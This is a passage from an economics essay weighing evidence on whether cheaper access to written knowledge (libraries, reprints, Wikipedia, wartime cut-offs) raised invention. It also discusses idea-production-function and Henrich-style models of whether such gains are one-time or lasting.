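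A better test would compare whole countries that cut postage or joined the telegraph network at different times. A national total includes the capital and does not change when an inventor moves between towns. If countries that cut postage early began to invent more soon afterwards, and their neighbours did not begin to invent less, total invention probably rose. Patent laws differed too much between countries to compare simple patent counts, but exhibits at the world's fairs, which began in London in 1851, could serve as a second measure for the later postal reforms and the telegraph.

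Within Britain, researchers could follow inventors instead of towns. The patent records of the 1830s and 1840s give names and addresses, so they should often show whether a new patentee in Exeter had previously worked in London. Adding London back into the count would also show whether the gains elsewhere came with a loss there. For BITNET, researchers could follow the collaborators newly connected scientists stopped working with, and count papers in all journals. They could also compare whole fields that got access at different times, since a field's total does not change when work moves from one university to another.

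Faster messages might also improve research without producing more patents. Two engineers in different towns who do not know about each other may spend a year on the same problem and file two patents for one improvement. A letter in the first month could let one of them work on something else. To detect this effect, researchers would have to count distinct inventions and check whether independent duplicates became rarer between places that had gained cheap contact. If they did, while the number of inventors and their budgets stayed the same, faster messages would have raised total invention even if the number of patents had not changed.

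## What happened when access to written knowledge was opened or cut off?

When people suddenly gained access to written knowledge, they usually produced more, and when a war cut them off, they produced less. Economists have found this in six settings, from small-town libraries to the split in world science after 1914. The findings are harder to dismiss because the changes in access came mostly from donors, officials and wars, not from growing demand for knowledge. But all six studies compare some people or documents with others, so they are better evidence that access matters than of how much faster the whole world would advance with more of it.

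### Opening a library

Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in the United States, many of them the first in their town. *Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) compares towns that got a library with towns that qualified and applied but never built one. Over the next 20 years, patenting in the library towns rose by 7 to 11 percent. For a town with five patents a year, that means one more patent every two or three years. Each estimate in that range has its own margin of error, so the true effect could lie outside the range.

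Both groups of towns had wanted a library, so comparing them is much better than comparing the library towns with all towns that had none. The main doubt is why some towns changed their minds. *'Novel' Ideas* (Berkes and Nencka, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes the comparison towns as places that had preliminary approval and then rejected Carnegie's offer. Carnegie expected a town to supply the land and pay the running costs every year, so the towns that refused may have been poor or had voters who disliked taxes, and they might have fallen behind anyway.

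A library could also attract new residents, who would bring patents with them. Michael Andrews found a similar effect when he compared American towns that won a new university with the runners-up, according to Furman, Nagler and Watzinger's *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021). The winners ended up with 45 percent more patents, mainly because their populations became denser rather than because the university passed on knowledge.

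Furman and colleagues themselves studied libraries with a much narrower collection. Before the internet, inventors could search the full set of American patents only at the Patent Office near Washington or at a few designated libraries. There were 20 of these in 1975, when the Patent Office set out to have at least one in every state, a goal it reached in 1997. The study compares patenting within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with patenting around 267 similar libraries in the same states, for five years before and after each opening. Patents near the new patent libraries rose by 3.2 a year per 100,000 people relative to the others, from a base of 17.7, so the gain was

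3.2 / 17.7 ≈ 18 percent.

The main estimates run from 8 to 20 percent, so the preferred one is near the top.

Several details suggest that people were reading the patents. The gain was largest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found that patents contain specific information and that inventors read them. It was much weaker more than 50 miles from the library. Most of the extra patents used words that were new to the area but had already appeared in patents elsewhere, as one would expect if inventors were picking up distant ideas. New and established inventors gained about equally, which counts against the idea that the library mattered mainly as a place to meet.

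The most serious doubt is that libraries volunteered for the programme, and librarians in towns full of inventors had more reason to join. Furman and colleagues interviewed librarians, who also mentioned reasons that had less to do with local invention, such as the appeal of an annual training trip to Washington. The order of openings supports their accounts, since Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got patent libraries before San Francisco did. Patenting also followed similar paths in the two groups before the openings.

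But in the year before opening, areas that were about to get a patent library already had more chemical patents than the comparison areas, 4.8 per 100,000 people compared with 2.5. If chemical patenting had then grown by 20 percent everywhere for reasons unrelated to libraries, the first group would have gained about 0.5 more patents per 100,000 people than the second, or roughly a seventh of the measured effect. So the initial difference could explain part of the gain, but it would take a very large boom in chemical patenting to explain all of it.

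### Cheap books and free articles

In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. According to a Cato Institute brief by the economists Biasi and Moser, each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the same book again. No publisher therefore had a lasting monopoly. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021), Biasi and Moser compared later citations to the reprinted books with citations to Swiss books in the same fields. They also compared how often English-language authors and authors writing in other languages cited the same German book, according to the American Economic Association's summary.

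Book prices fell by 25 percent and citations rose by 67 percent, according to the economists' own column, quoted in Boing Boing (2018). The sample covers 283 chemistry and mathematics books and citations from 1920 to 1970. Scientists usually cite a few books very often and most books rarely, so the average can depend heavily on a few famous titles.

Each comparison partly makes up for a weakness in the other. The enormous growth of American science after the war should have raised English-language citations to Swiss books as well as German ones. If the German books were better than the Swiss ones, that should have affected citations in every language. Neither comparison accounts for how titles were chosen for reprinting. Whoever chose them would naturally have picked German books that American scientists were about to need, and English-language citations to those books would have risen faster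 even without a reprint.

The response is also surprisingly large for a 25 percent price cut. The war had made German books hard to import at any price, so for many readers the choice may have been between a reprint and no book. In that case, access improved much more than the price cut suggests. The study is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show what a 25 percent discount would do in peacetime.

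Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, had PhD students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. To avoid selection bias, they posted a randomly chosen half in January 2015 and held back the rest (Zastrow 2017, *Nature*). They then checked whether the wording of later scientific papers moved closer to the posted articles than to the unposted ones.

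The Wikipedia articles posted in Thompson and Hanley's experiment averaged about 4,400 views a month each, according to MIT CSAIL, where Thompson worked. Thompson and Hanley also looked at thousands of existing articles and found that wording in Wikipedia and in later papers tended to change together, but that could happen because both describe the same new discoveries. *Wikipedia could be good for research* (2021), a blog post by an economist, therefore treats only the experiment as evidence that Wikipedia influenced the papers.

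With only about 21 articles in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain even though the lottery was fair. A larger doubt is whether changes in the wording of papers reflect changes in the research itself. A chemist who reads a clear summary may use its terms in a paper that would have reported the same experiment anyway. The articles also contained only what chemists had already published. Thompson and Hanley therefore lowered access cost in Mokyr's sense and showed that scientists noticed, but this does not establish whether those scientists then discovered more.

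### Cut off by war

The First World War divided scientists into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers (mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary). After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared those in fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp with those in fields that had relied on leading research from home.

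Harvard librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, so we can see how much the First World War delayed deliveries. A German chemistry journal that took about 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

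Scientists then cited much less recent work from the other camp, and its share of references fell by about 85 percent relative to research from home. But they kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers, which suggests that they had not seen the new ones and were not just refusing to credit them.

American biochemistry and biology illustrate the main comparison. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to work from the other camp, mostly from Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6 percent. The estimate implies that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers than they would have if they had followed the biologists' path, a loss of one paper per scientist every six or seven years. Scaling by the published standard error gives a 95 percent range of roughly 9 to 57 percent for this shortfall.

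Iaria and colleagues checked many other ways the war could have caused this. The result holds after they adjust for deaths and for fighting on a country's own soil, and when they leave out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas. Foreign journals from a scientist's own side also arrived late, and scientists who had relied on that research seem to have lost about half as much, as we would expect if delays caused the loss. But that estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be zero.

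The hardest fact to explain is that the affected scientists' output had still not caught up in 1930, although the boycott had ended by 1926 and German journals were arriving almost as quickly as before. Several years out of touch may have damaged careers permanently, or something else about these fields may have changed around 1914. The war also took away visits, conferences and chances to study in Germany, so part of what scientists lost was tacit knowledge.

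### Patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War the American Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, then cancelled them all at once when the war ended. Inventors under an order could not disclose their work or apply for patents abroad. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared firms that received many orders with firms that received few, and patents that stayed secret for a long time with patents that soon became public.

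Later inventors made less use of patents that had been kept secret longer. Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. This comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of secrecy, because inventors were working on different things at the start and end of the war. Furman and colleagues mention another result from the same research, that words from secret chemical patents were less likely to appear in chemical product catalogues.

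Secrecy also stopped inventors from selling their inventions or suing people who copied them, which makes the results hard to interpret. Affected firms moved their patenting to other technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Gross reports that this was especially true of firms outside the wartime research effort, and that some stopped patenting altogether for a time. A firm might do this because it could no longer read its rivals' work or because it expected to earn nothing from its own. The citation result is better evidence about access because it concerns what other inventors did with the patents.

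Furman and colleagues summarize two studies that link greater access to patents with more citations. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied secrecy orders from 1982 to 2002 and found that patents that a secret patent had built on received fewer citations while the secrecy lasted. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu found that other inventors cited patents sooner and more often when American law required patent applications to be published earlier.

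### Frontier work and average work

The First World War study is the only one of the six that measures how much the very best research matters. Iaria and colleagues repeated their analysis, defining leading research in turn as the top 1, 3 and 5 percent of papers by citations. Each estimate in the table is the change in a scientist's yearly output, in standard deviations, if all of a field's references had gone to leading enemy research instead of leading home research. No real field came close to that, so only the comparison between rows is useful.

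| Definition of leading research | Papers published | 95 percent range | New scientific terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | −1.73 | −2.98 to −0.48 | −1.23 |
| Top 3 percent | −0.78 | −1.34 to −0.23 | −0.31 |
| Top 5 percent | −0.38 | −0.81 to 0.05 | −0.18 |

The top 5 percent includes the top 1 percent. If adding the next few percent of papers shrinks the estimate this much, losing those papers must have hurt much less than losing the best ones. The ranges overlap, so this order is less certain than the main figures suggest. But the order is the same for papers, new terms and terms that later appeared in patents.

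The estimate implies that affected fields lost nearly all their chance of producing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination. That chance was already only about one in a thousand per scientist per year, and the sample includes just 234 nominees. The estimated loss ranges from about 25% to more than 100%, so the safest conclusion is that it was probably large.

Nobody in 1913 could have known for certain which papers would end up in the top 1 percent, because the ranking counts citations up to the present. Even a scientist with access to every journal had to pick out the one paper in a hundred that mattered. Iaria and colleagues think finding the important papers is now the main obstacle to access, since anyone with a subscription can get papers instantly but nobody can read the millions published each year.

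The fall in papers was 5 to 15 times as large for scientists above the median in productivity as for those below it, depending on the measure. The less productive half lost more as a share of their prewar output, but the number of papers lost is what matters for the pace of discovery. For example, a scientist who goes from ten papers to eight loses 20 percent and one who goes from one paper to 0.6 loses 40 percent, but the first loss is five times as many papers.

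Opening access seems to have helped a different group, researchers outside the richest and top-ranked institutions. Biasi and Moser (2018) found in a working paper that cheap reprints reached poorer libraries and that citations rose most in places that received the books. According to *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), the Wikipedia articles had more influence in developing countries, where scientists often lack journal subscriptions. BITNET likewise helped middle-ranked universities most.

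These patterns are compatible. Cheaper access can help only people who lacked it, and the richest universities could already afford German books before the war. Losing access hurts everyone who was using it, and the best scientists were using it most. The people who gained from the reprints were still trained chemists and mathematicians, which fits the third view. In an earlier version of their paper, Biasi and Moser report that mathematics gained especially, and suggest that this is because mathematicians depend more on skill than on equipment. Chemists may still need a laboratory to use what they read.

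None of the four openings shows that wider access produced more frontier work. Furman and colleagues found that the average quality of patents did not fall, which suggests that the extra patents were of ordinary quality rather than trivial. The evidence that access to frontier research matters most therefore comes from a single episode in which scientists lost that access.

### The estimates side by side

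| Event | Change in access | Change in output | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie libraries, 1883–1919 | Often a town's first public library | Patents up 7 to 11 percent over 20 years | Towns that applied but did not build |
| Patent libraries, 1975–1997 | Full patent collection within 15 miles | Patents up 18 percent (estimates from 8 to 20) | Areas around similar libraries |
| German book licences, 1942 | Prices down 25 percent, and more copies in poorer libraries | Citations up 67 percent | Swiss books, and authors in other languages |
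| Wikipedia trial, 2015 | Free summary with about 4,400 views a month | Later papers closer in wording | Articles held back at random |
| War and boycott, 1914–1926 | Delay for a German journal up from 26 to about 500 days, then about 100 | American biochemists' papers down by about a third (range 9 to 57 percent) | American biologists |
| Secrecy orders, 1940–1945 | Patents hidden for up to about five years | Citations about 13 percent lower | Secret patents filed in 1945 |

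Output moved in the same direction as access in every row, but the sizes of the effects are not comparable. Citations rose more than patents after the penny post, which isn't surprising, since a citation takes a line of text and a patent may take years of work. The changes in access differ just as much. Moving a patent collection from Washington to the next town saves readers a journey, while a journal that arrives 500 days late may reach them after someone else has finished the research.

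### Why local effects don't add up to a world rate

The 18 percent increase in the second row is for the areas around the 45 new libraries, so it doesn't mean that giving everyone a patent library would raise invention by as much. Those areas had about 725,000 people each on average, so 3.2 extra patents per 100,000 people comes to about 23 a year in each area, or about 1,000 in all. American inventors received some 30,000 to 60,000 patents a year in that period, so the national gain would be around 2 or 3 percent, even if every extra patent was a net addition.

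As with the penny post, part of the gain may have come at other towns' expense, and an engineer who files for a patent first may beat a rival who was about to file for the same thing. Furman and colleagues found no sign that activity had simply moved from nearby areas, but they could not check for rivals a thousand miles away. In the secrecy study, firms clearly moved their research from one technology to another. Comparing affected technologies with the rest would count such a move twice, as a loss on one side and a gain on the other.

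The chance that someone else would have made the same discovery matters most for the evidence from the war. Suppose an American biochemist would have discovered something in 1920 if the German journals had arrived on time, and a German discovers it in 1921 instead. The American publishes one paper fewer, but the world has lost only a year. If nobody else would have found it for decades, the world's loss is much larger. Comparing biochemists with biologists gives the same result in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much the world lost.

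These comparisons can also be biased in the other direction because, like those for the penny post, they miss any effect common to both groups. Iaria and colleagues' method therefore leaves out the general fall in scientists' output during the war and the boycott. That fall probably came partly from broken contact between countries and partly from the war itself, and nobody has separated the two effects.

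The Carnegie and patent library gains also can't be multiplied to predict that a town with both would have nearly 30 percent more patents. The second library helps only with questions that the first one couldn't answer, and neither helps an inventor who is short of money or time. Furman and colleagues also warn that firms may spend less on research if rivals can read and build on their inventions more easily. This would hold back invention everywhere, including in the comparison areas, so it would not appear in the local estimates.

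### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would change access to a whole subject at once, worldwide. Publishers of subscription journals could choose several hundred narrow research topics and make every paper on a randomly chosen half of them free to everyone. Researchers could still switch topics, so the trial would also have to record how many people worked on each topic and how much funding they had.

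The outcome measured should be discoveries, not citations or wording. Before the lottery, specialists could list the open problems in each topic. Ten years later, a panel that did not know which topics had been free could judge how many of those problems researchers had solved and how important the solutions were.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one on Wikipedia. Suppose a typical topic produces four solved problems in ten years, with the usual random variation for rare events, and free access raises this by 10 percent, to 4.4. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

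2 × 2.8² × 4 / 0.4² ≈ 390 topics,

where 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that level of confidence. With only 21 topics in each group, the trial could reliably detect nothing smaller than a gain of about 43 percent.

Another lottery could separate the effect of frontier work from that of older work. It would give some topics free access only to papers from the last two years, and others only to older papers. If Iaria and colleagues are right about the importance of frontier work, the recent papers should provide most of the benefit, at least for researchers who can tell which ones matter.

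The biggest practical obstacle is that many scientists without a subscription already get papers from colleagues, authors' websites or pirate libraries. The lottery would then change access much less than it appeared to, and a small effect would be weak evidence of how much access matters. Counting downloads from places that had no subscription would show how much access had changed.

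## Does cheaper transmission raise the growth rate or give a one-time gain?

Cheaper transmission probably gives a one-time gain, though the full gain can take decades or centuries to arrive. Economists call this a *level effect*: people end up knowing or producing more than they otherwise would have, and growth then returns to its old rate. A *growth effect* is a lasting rise in the growth rate. For about 80 years, a one-time gain of 50 percent raises output more than an increase in annual growth from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. After that, the faster growth raises output more, by a widening margin.

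Spreading existing techniques faster normally gives a one-time gain by itself. Suppose the best techniques improve by 1 percent a year and the average workshop is 20 years behind them. If cheaper manuals cut the delay to ten years, the average workshop becomes about 10 percent more productive than it would have been. Its productivity then goes back to growing by 1 percent a year, because it can only copy techniques that already exist.

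Some economists have built models in which diffusion alone keeps growth going forever. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that these models need "very special assumptions", such as that there is always someone with a better technique to copy. Without such an assumption, cheaper transmission can permanently raise the growth rate only if it helps people find new ideas faster.

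### Ideas that get harder to find

Many economists describe the search for ideas with an equation called the *idea production function*:

new ideas per year = δ × *S*^λ × *A*^φ.

*S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers discovering the same things. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many.

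The exponent φ measures how the existing stock affects the search. Above zero, old ideas help people find new ones. Below zero, each discovery makes the next one harder, perhaps because people find the easy ones first. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = δ × *S*^λ / *A*^(1−φ).

As long as φ is below 1, a growing stock of ideas pulls the growth rate down, and only more research effort can hold it up. For growth to stay steady, effort has to grow β times as fast as ideas, where

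β = (1 − φ) / λ.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how fast this happens. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and similar work by the wages of highly educated men. According to their 2017 draft, this number rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth fell somewhat. They put β at 3.4, and Jones rounds it to about 3.

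The estimate of β is open to doubt. Productivity also rises when workers move to better-run firms, which has nothing to do with new ideas, and American firms use ideas from abroad. The draft also mentions that established firms may be doing more research just to defend their markets. If so, true research effort has grown less than measured effort, and the estimate is too high.

### Ten times the effort

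Cheaper transmission can work like extra research effort. A chemist who spends one day a week searching for papers, or repeating experiments that someone else has already done, could spend that day on new work. (Copying a researcher's abilities would also save years of training.) Suppose cheaper transmission multiplies effective effort once by a factor *m*. The growth rate immediately jumps by *m*^λ. But the stock of ideas then grows faster, so ideas become harder to find sooner, and the extra growth fades. It is gone when *A*^(1−φ) has risen by the same factor as *S*^λ, which leaves the stock higher by

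*m*^(λ/(1−φ)) = *m*^(1/β).

With *m* = 10 and β = 3, the lasting gain is 10^(1/3), or about 2.15 times. The table follows this example year by year, using a formula that Jones derives. It assumes that λ is 1, that ideas would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, and that the number of researchers keeps growing by 3 percent a year. (That is close to the rate since the early 1990s in the rich countries, China and Russia combined.)

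| Years after the change | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 1.00 times |
| 10 | 3.0 percent | 1.49 times |
| 25 | 1.7 percent | 1.79 times |
| 50 | 1.3 percent | 2.00 times |
| 100 | 1.05 percent | 2.12 times |
| Eventually | 1 percent | 2.15 times |

Half of the extra growth disappears in about three years, and growth eventually returns to its previous pace. In the long run, the world remains about 77 years ahead of where it would have been, which is an enormous benefit.

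Most improvements in transmission could also raise effective effort by far less than tenfold. If the chemist loses one day in five, recovering it multiplies effort by 1.25, for a lasting gain of about 8 percent (1.25^(1/3)). A lower λ with the same β would make the first jump in growth smaller and slower to fade, but the lasting gain would be the same.

The value of β makes a much bigger difference. The 2017 draft estimates it separately for several products, with two versions for each crop.

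| Field | β | Lasting gain from ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| Sales of American firms | 1.1 | 8 times |
| American economy | 3.4 | 2.0 times |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 1.8 to 1.4 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 1.7 to 1.4 times |

The chip figure is more plausible than it looks, because chips were already improving by 35 percent a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain takes about 33 years.

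Jones also mentions studies of regions that received many migrants, such as the West German districts where refugees from the east settled after the Second World War. These studies find much larger gains from having more people, with estimates of 1/β from 0.7 to 1.3. At those values, ten times the effort would bring a lasting gain of between 5 and 20 times. Jones suspects that some of this gain came from activity that moved in from other regions, a problem that also affects the comparisons of printing towns and of towns with cheap post. National data avoid that problem, so a β of around 3 is the better guess for a whole economy.

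### What would make the gain last

The gain would last if φ were exactly 1. The stock of ideas would then drop out of the formula for growth, and ten times the effort would make growth up to ten times as fast forever. Many growth models assume φ = 1 because it is convenient. Bloom and colleagues tested this by dividing growth by the number of researchers, a ratio they call research productivity. If φ and λ were both 1, this ratio would stay constant. It fell 41-fold for the American economy between the 1930s and the 2000s, and it fell for nearly every product they studied, though one of their two measures for cotton was an exception.

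Cheaper transmission could still raise the growth rate permanently by raising φ part of the way to 1. If φ rose from −2 to −1 with λ at 1, β would fall from 3 to 2. If the number of researchers grew by 3 percent a year, ideas would then grow by 1.5 percent a year in the long run instead of 1 percent. A rise in φ is plausible because old ideas help more when people can find them and, as in Weitzman's model, combine them. Koschnick's finding that English craft writers began to benefit from science only in the 1740s could be a sign of one, though he measured links between texts, not φ. But research productivity kept falling as photocopiers, databases and the web spread, so if they raised φ, they didn't raise it enough to stop the decline.

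More ideas could also lead to more research effort. In a farming society, a better plough feeds more people, some of whom may think of further improvements, and in a rich society, higher incomes pay for more laboratories. But with β at 3, the extra growth would fade unless effort rose with the cube of the stock of ideas, so that twice as many ideas led to eight times as much research. If effort rose only in proportion to ideas, the lasting gain from *m* = 10 would be 10^(1/2), or 3.2 times instead of 2.15, but the growth rate would not be permanently higher.

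Jones describes a version of this feedback in which machines do part of the research. Machines multiply as the economy grows, so some of the effort no longer depends on the number of people. In the long run,

growth of ideas = population growth / (β − share of research tasks done by machines).

With population growing by 1 percent a year and β at 3, ideas grow by 0.33 percent a year if people do all the research and by 0.40 percent if machines do half. If β were below 1, at two-thirds for example, growth would explode once machines did two-thirds of the tasks. Jones cautions that microscopes, computers and gene sequencers have been taking over research tasks for a century and American growth has not risen, although it might have slowed without them.

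### Skill that is lost in copying

In the idea production function, everyone can use every idea as soon as someone has it, so the function leaves out the loss of content in transmission. Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) starts from that loss and tries to explain how people improve crafts that nobody fully understands, and why they sometimes lose those crafts.

In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their master, and α is the typical shortfall. Their results also vary, by an amount that can be called β′ (unrelated to the β above). A few learners do better than the master through a lucky mistake or an experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The change in the group's average skill each generation is

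−α + β′ × (0.577 + ln *N*).

The logarithm appears because the best learner in a larger group is more skilled, but each further improvement takes many more people. Suppose α is 7 and β′ is 1. In a group of 1,000, average skill changes by −7 + 0.577 + 6.908, or about 0.49 per generation. In a group of 500, it falls by about 0.21. The break-even size is e^(7 − 0.577), or about 620 learners. In smaller groups, the occasional improvement doesn't make up for what everyone else loses, so average skill declines even though every learner copies the most skilled person.

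A craft with a lower α relative to β′ needs far fewer people. If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, a simple skill with an α/β′ ratio of 5 keeps improving, though more slowly, while a hard one with a ratio of 8 goes from gaining 0.87 per generation to losing 0.74. A shrinking population should therefore lose its most difficult techniques and keep its easy ones.

### The tools that Tasmania lost

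Henrich applied this to Tasmania. People reached it on foot about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn-bark canoes.

Archaeologists can trace part of the loss at a site called Rocky Cape, where there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen by 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared from the record. Tasmanians probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothes, and in historical times people wore a wallaby skin tied over the shoulders and spread grease on their bodies. Stone tools meanwhile got somewhat better, which fits the prediction that simple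 skills survive. Henrich estimates that about 800 to 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 inhabitants could learn any one craft.

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them. Henrich's best reply is to compare them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America. The Fuegians also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, nets, fishing spears and sewn canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with the mainland.

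Chance could also explain the loss, since a small group can forget a craft when its few experts happen to die. But chance should remove simple and difficult skills alike, and over thousands of years someone should have reinvented the useful ones. In Henrich's model, people may reinvent a skill many times, but the group cannot keep it.

The claim about fishing is the most famous part of the story and the least certain. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Henrich took this as a sign that people had stopped fishing. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Never learning to fish on a cold island full of fish would still need an explanation.

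Critics have since argued that population size matters in models like Henrich's only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with what archaeologists and anthropologists have found. Henrich's assumption that every learner identifies and copies the single best person is a strong simplification. He shows that his threshold stays the same if people sometimes learn from their parents instead, but his calculation assumes that children copy their parents with no loss on average.

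A further weakness is that nobody has measured α or β′ for any Tasmanian craft. The break-even group size is about 83 when α/β′ is 5, about 620 when it is 7 and about 12,000 when it is 10, so a researcher could explain the loss or survival of almost any skill by choosing the ratio afterwards. Tasmania is good evidence that an isolated people can lose useful techniques, but much weaker evidence that population size was the reason.

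### When everyone copies the same thing

Henrich's equation gives an odd result if cheaper transmission removes the shortfall completely, so that α falls from 7 to 0, while learners' results vary as much as before. The table shows the effect on the rate of progress.

| Learners | Gain per generation with loss | Gain without loss | Speed-up | Variation that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 7.49 | 15 times | 6 percent |
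| 10,000 | 2.79 | 9.79 | 3.5 times | 28 percent |
| 100,000 | 5.09 | 12.09 | 2.4 times | 42 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 7.39 | 14.39 | 1.9 times | 51 percent |

In this model, removing the loss, for example with a perfect manual, helps a small group a great deal and a large one much less, because a large group already has enough lucky learners to make up for most of what the others lose.

The last column covers the case where better copying also makes learners more alike. It gives the share of the old variation that has to remain for progress to be as fast as before. A group of 1,000 can lose nearly all of its variation and still progress as fast, while a group of a million has to keep about half. If copying is perfect in the strict sense that every learner does exactly what the master did, β′ is also zero, so everyone reaches the best person's level once and then progress stops.

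The benefit of lossless copying therefore depends on learners starting from an exact copy and then trying different things. A printed manual can have no effect on that habit, or it can make one method the standard and discourage others.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested something similar in a laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students at Montpellier worked at computers in groups of six, mixing six ingredients to find a cure for an imaginary virus. The best remedies required two intermediate discoveries, A and B. Students in fully connected groups could always see the solutions of everyone in their group, while those in partly connected groups could see only the solutions of a subset.

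None of the fully connected groups found the most complex remedies. The success rate among partially connected groups was 58 percent, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). If the 24 groups were split evenly between the two kinds, that would be seven of twelve against none. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 400 tries.

The partly connected groups also produced more varied solutions. When everyone can see the first good remedy, they all have reason to copy it and build on it, so a group that starts with A may never find B. Students who can't see it keep trying other things, and some find B. The group then needs enough contact for somebody to combine A and B. Complete isolation would have kept the variety but made combining them much harder. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, argue that progress is fastest when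 a population is partly but not completely divided.

The task was designed to reward variety. If each remedy had led directly to the next, a group that saw everything would probably have advanced fastest. The experiment shows that full connection can hold a group back when progress depends on combining separate discoveries, but not how often real research is like that. Six students working for one session are also very different from thousands of researchers, who want credit for new results and so have a strong reason not to do what everyone else is doing.

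### Why Henrich's gain seems permanent

In Henrich's equation, a lower α raises the rate of progress forever, which looks like a growth effect. This happens because α stays the same however skilled people become. But his account of Tasmania suggests that α should rise with skill, because he says that harder skills lose more in copying and that a declining craft settles at a simpler level that people can maintain.

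Suppose that every ten points of skill add 1 to the loss, with β′ at 1 and 1,000 learners. Skill rises until the loss cancels the gain from copying the best person, at about 75 points. If cheaper transmission halves the loss at every level, skill rises to about 150 points and stops again. In this case, cheaper transmission gives a one-time gain, not a permanently higher growth rate. About a twentieth of the remaining gap closes in each generation, so skill takes 13 or 14 generations, more than three centuries, to get halfway from 75 points to 150.

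The idea production function and Henrich's model therefore agree that whether a gain lasts depends on whether progress gets harder as people know more, either because new ideas are harder to find or because difficult skills are harder to pass on. Bloom and colleagues have strong evidence that new ideas became harder to find, at least in the twentieth century. Nobody has comparable data for craft skills.

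### Level effects in slow economies

The same mathematics helps explain why economists can't find the effect of printing in the early national accounts. Suppose Europe's stock of ideas was growing by 0.1 percent a year in 1450, printing doubled effective research effort, and β was already 3, though nobody has measured β for that period. The stock of ideas would eventually be 26 percent higher than without printing, but because growth was so slow, it would be only about 8 percent higher after one century and 17 percent after three. The extra growth in the first century, about 0.08 percentage points a year, would be too small to see in Clark's English figures, which swing by more than a third.

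This helps explain a long delay between Gutenberg and any visible effect, but it can't explain the Industrial Revolution, because a fading gain from 1450 would have been adding less and less by 1800. To keep growth high, research effort had to keep growing, or old ideas had to become more helpful. Cheaper transmission may have contributed to either of these, but nothing in the model implies that it was enough.

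China's history also fits a one-time gain, since woodblock printing could have improved technique early on, after which progress continued at its old slow rate. But so many other explanations fit China's history that it is only weak evidence for this one. It is also weak evidence for the idea that Europe, with its many rival states and languages, was the partly connected group and China the fully connected one.

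A long series of one-time gains can also look like a permanent rise in the growth rate. Jones estimates that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and that only 0.3 percentage points of this came from population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in his model. The rest came from changes that must end, such as more schooling, more women in paid work and a rising share of people doing research. Cheaper transmission may have worked the same way. If paper, printing, the post and later inventions had together multiplied effective effort by 1.5 every century, they would have added about 0.14 percentage points a year to growth for as long as such improvements continued. Copying and sending a text now costs close to nothing, so further gains from cheaper transmission would have to come from lower access costs or from passing on what texts leave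 out.

### Data that would tell the two apart

National growth rates are too erratic to settle the question by tracking them after knowledge becomes easier to transmit. The change that gives chemists back one day in five would raise growth from 1 percent to 1.25 percent. After 25 years, growth would have fallen back to 1.10 percent if this were a level effect, but would still be 1.25 percent if it were a growth effect. If growth varies from year to year by about 1.5 percentage points, even an average over a century is uncertain by about 0.15 points, which is as large as the difference between the two cases.

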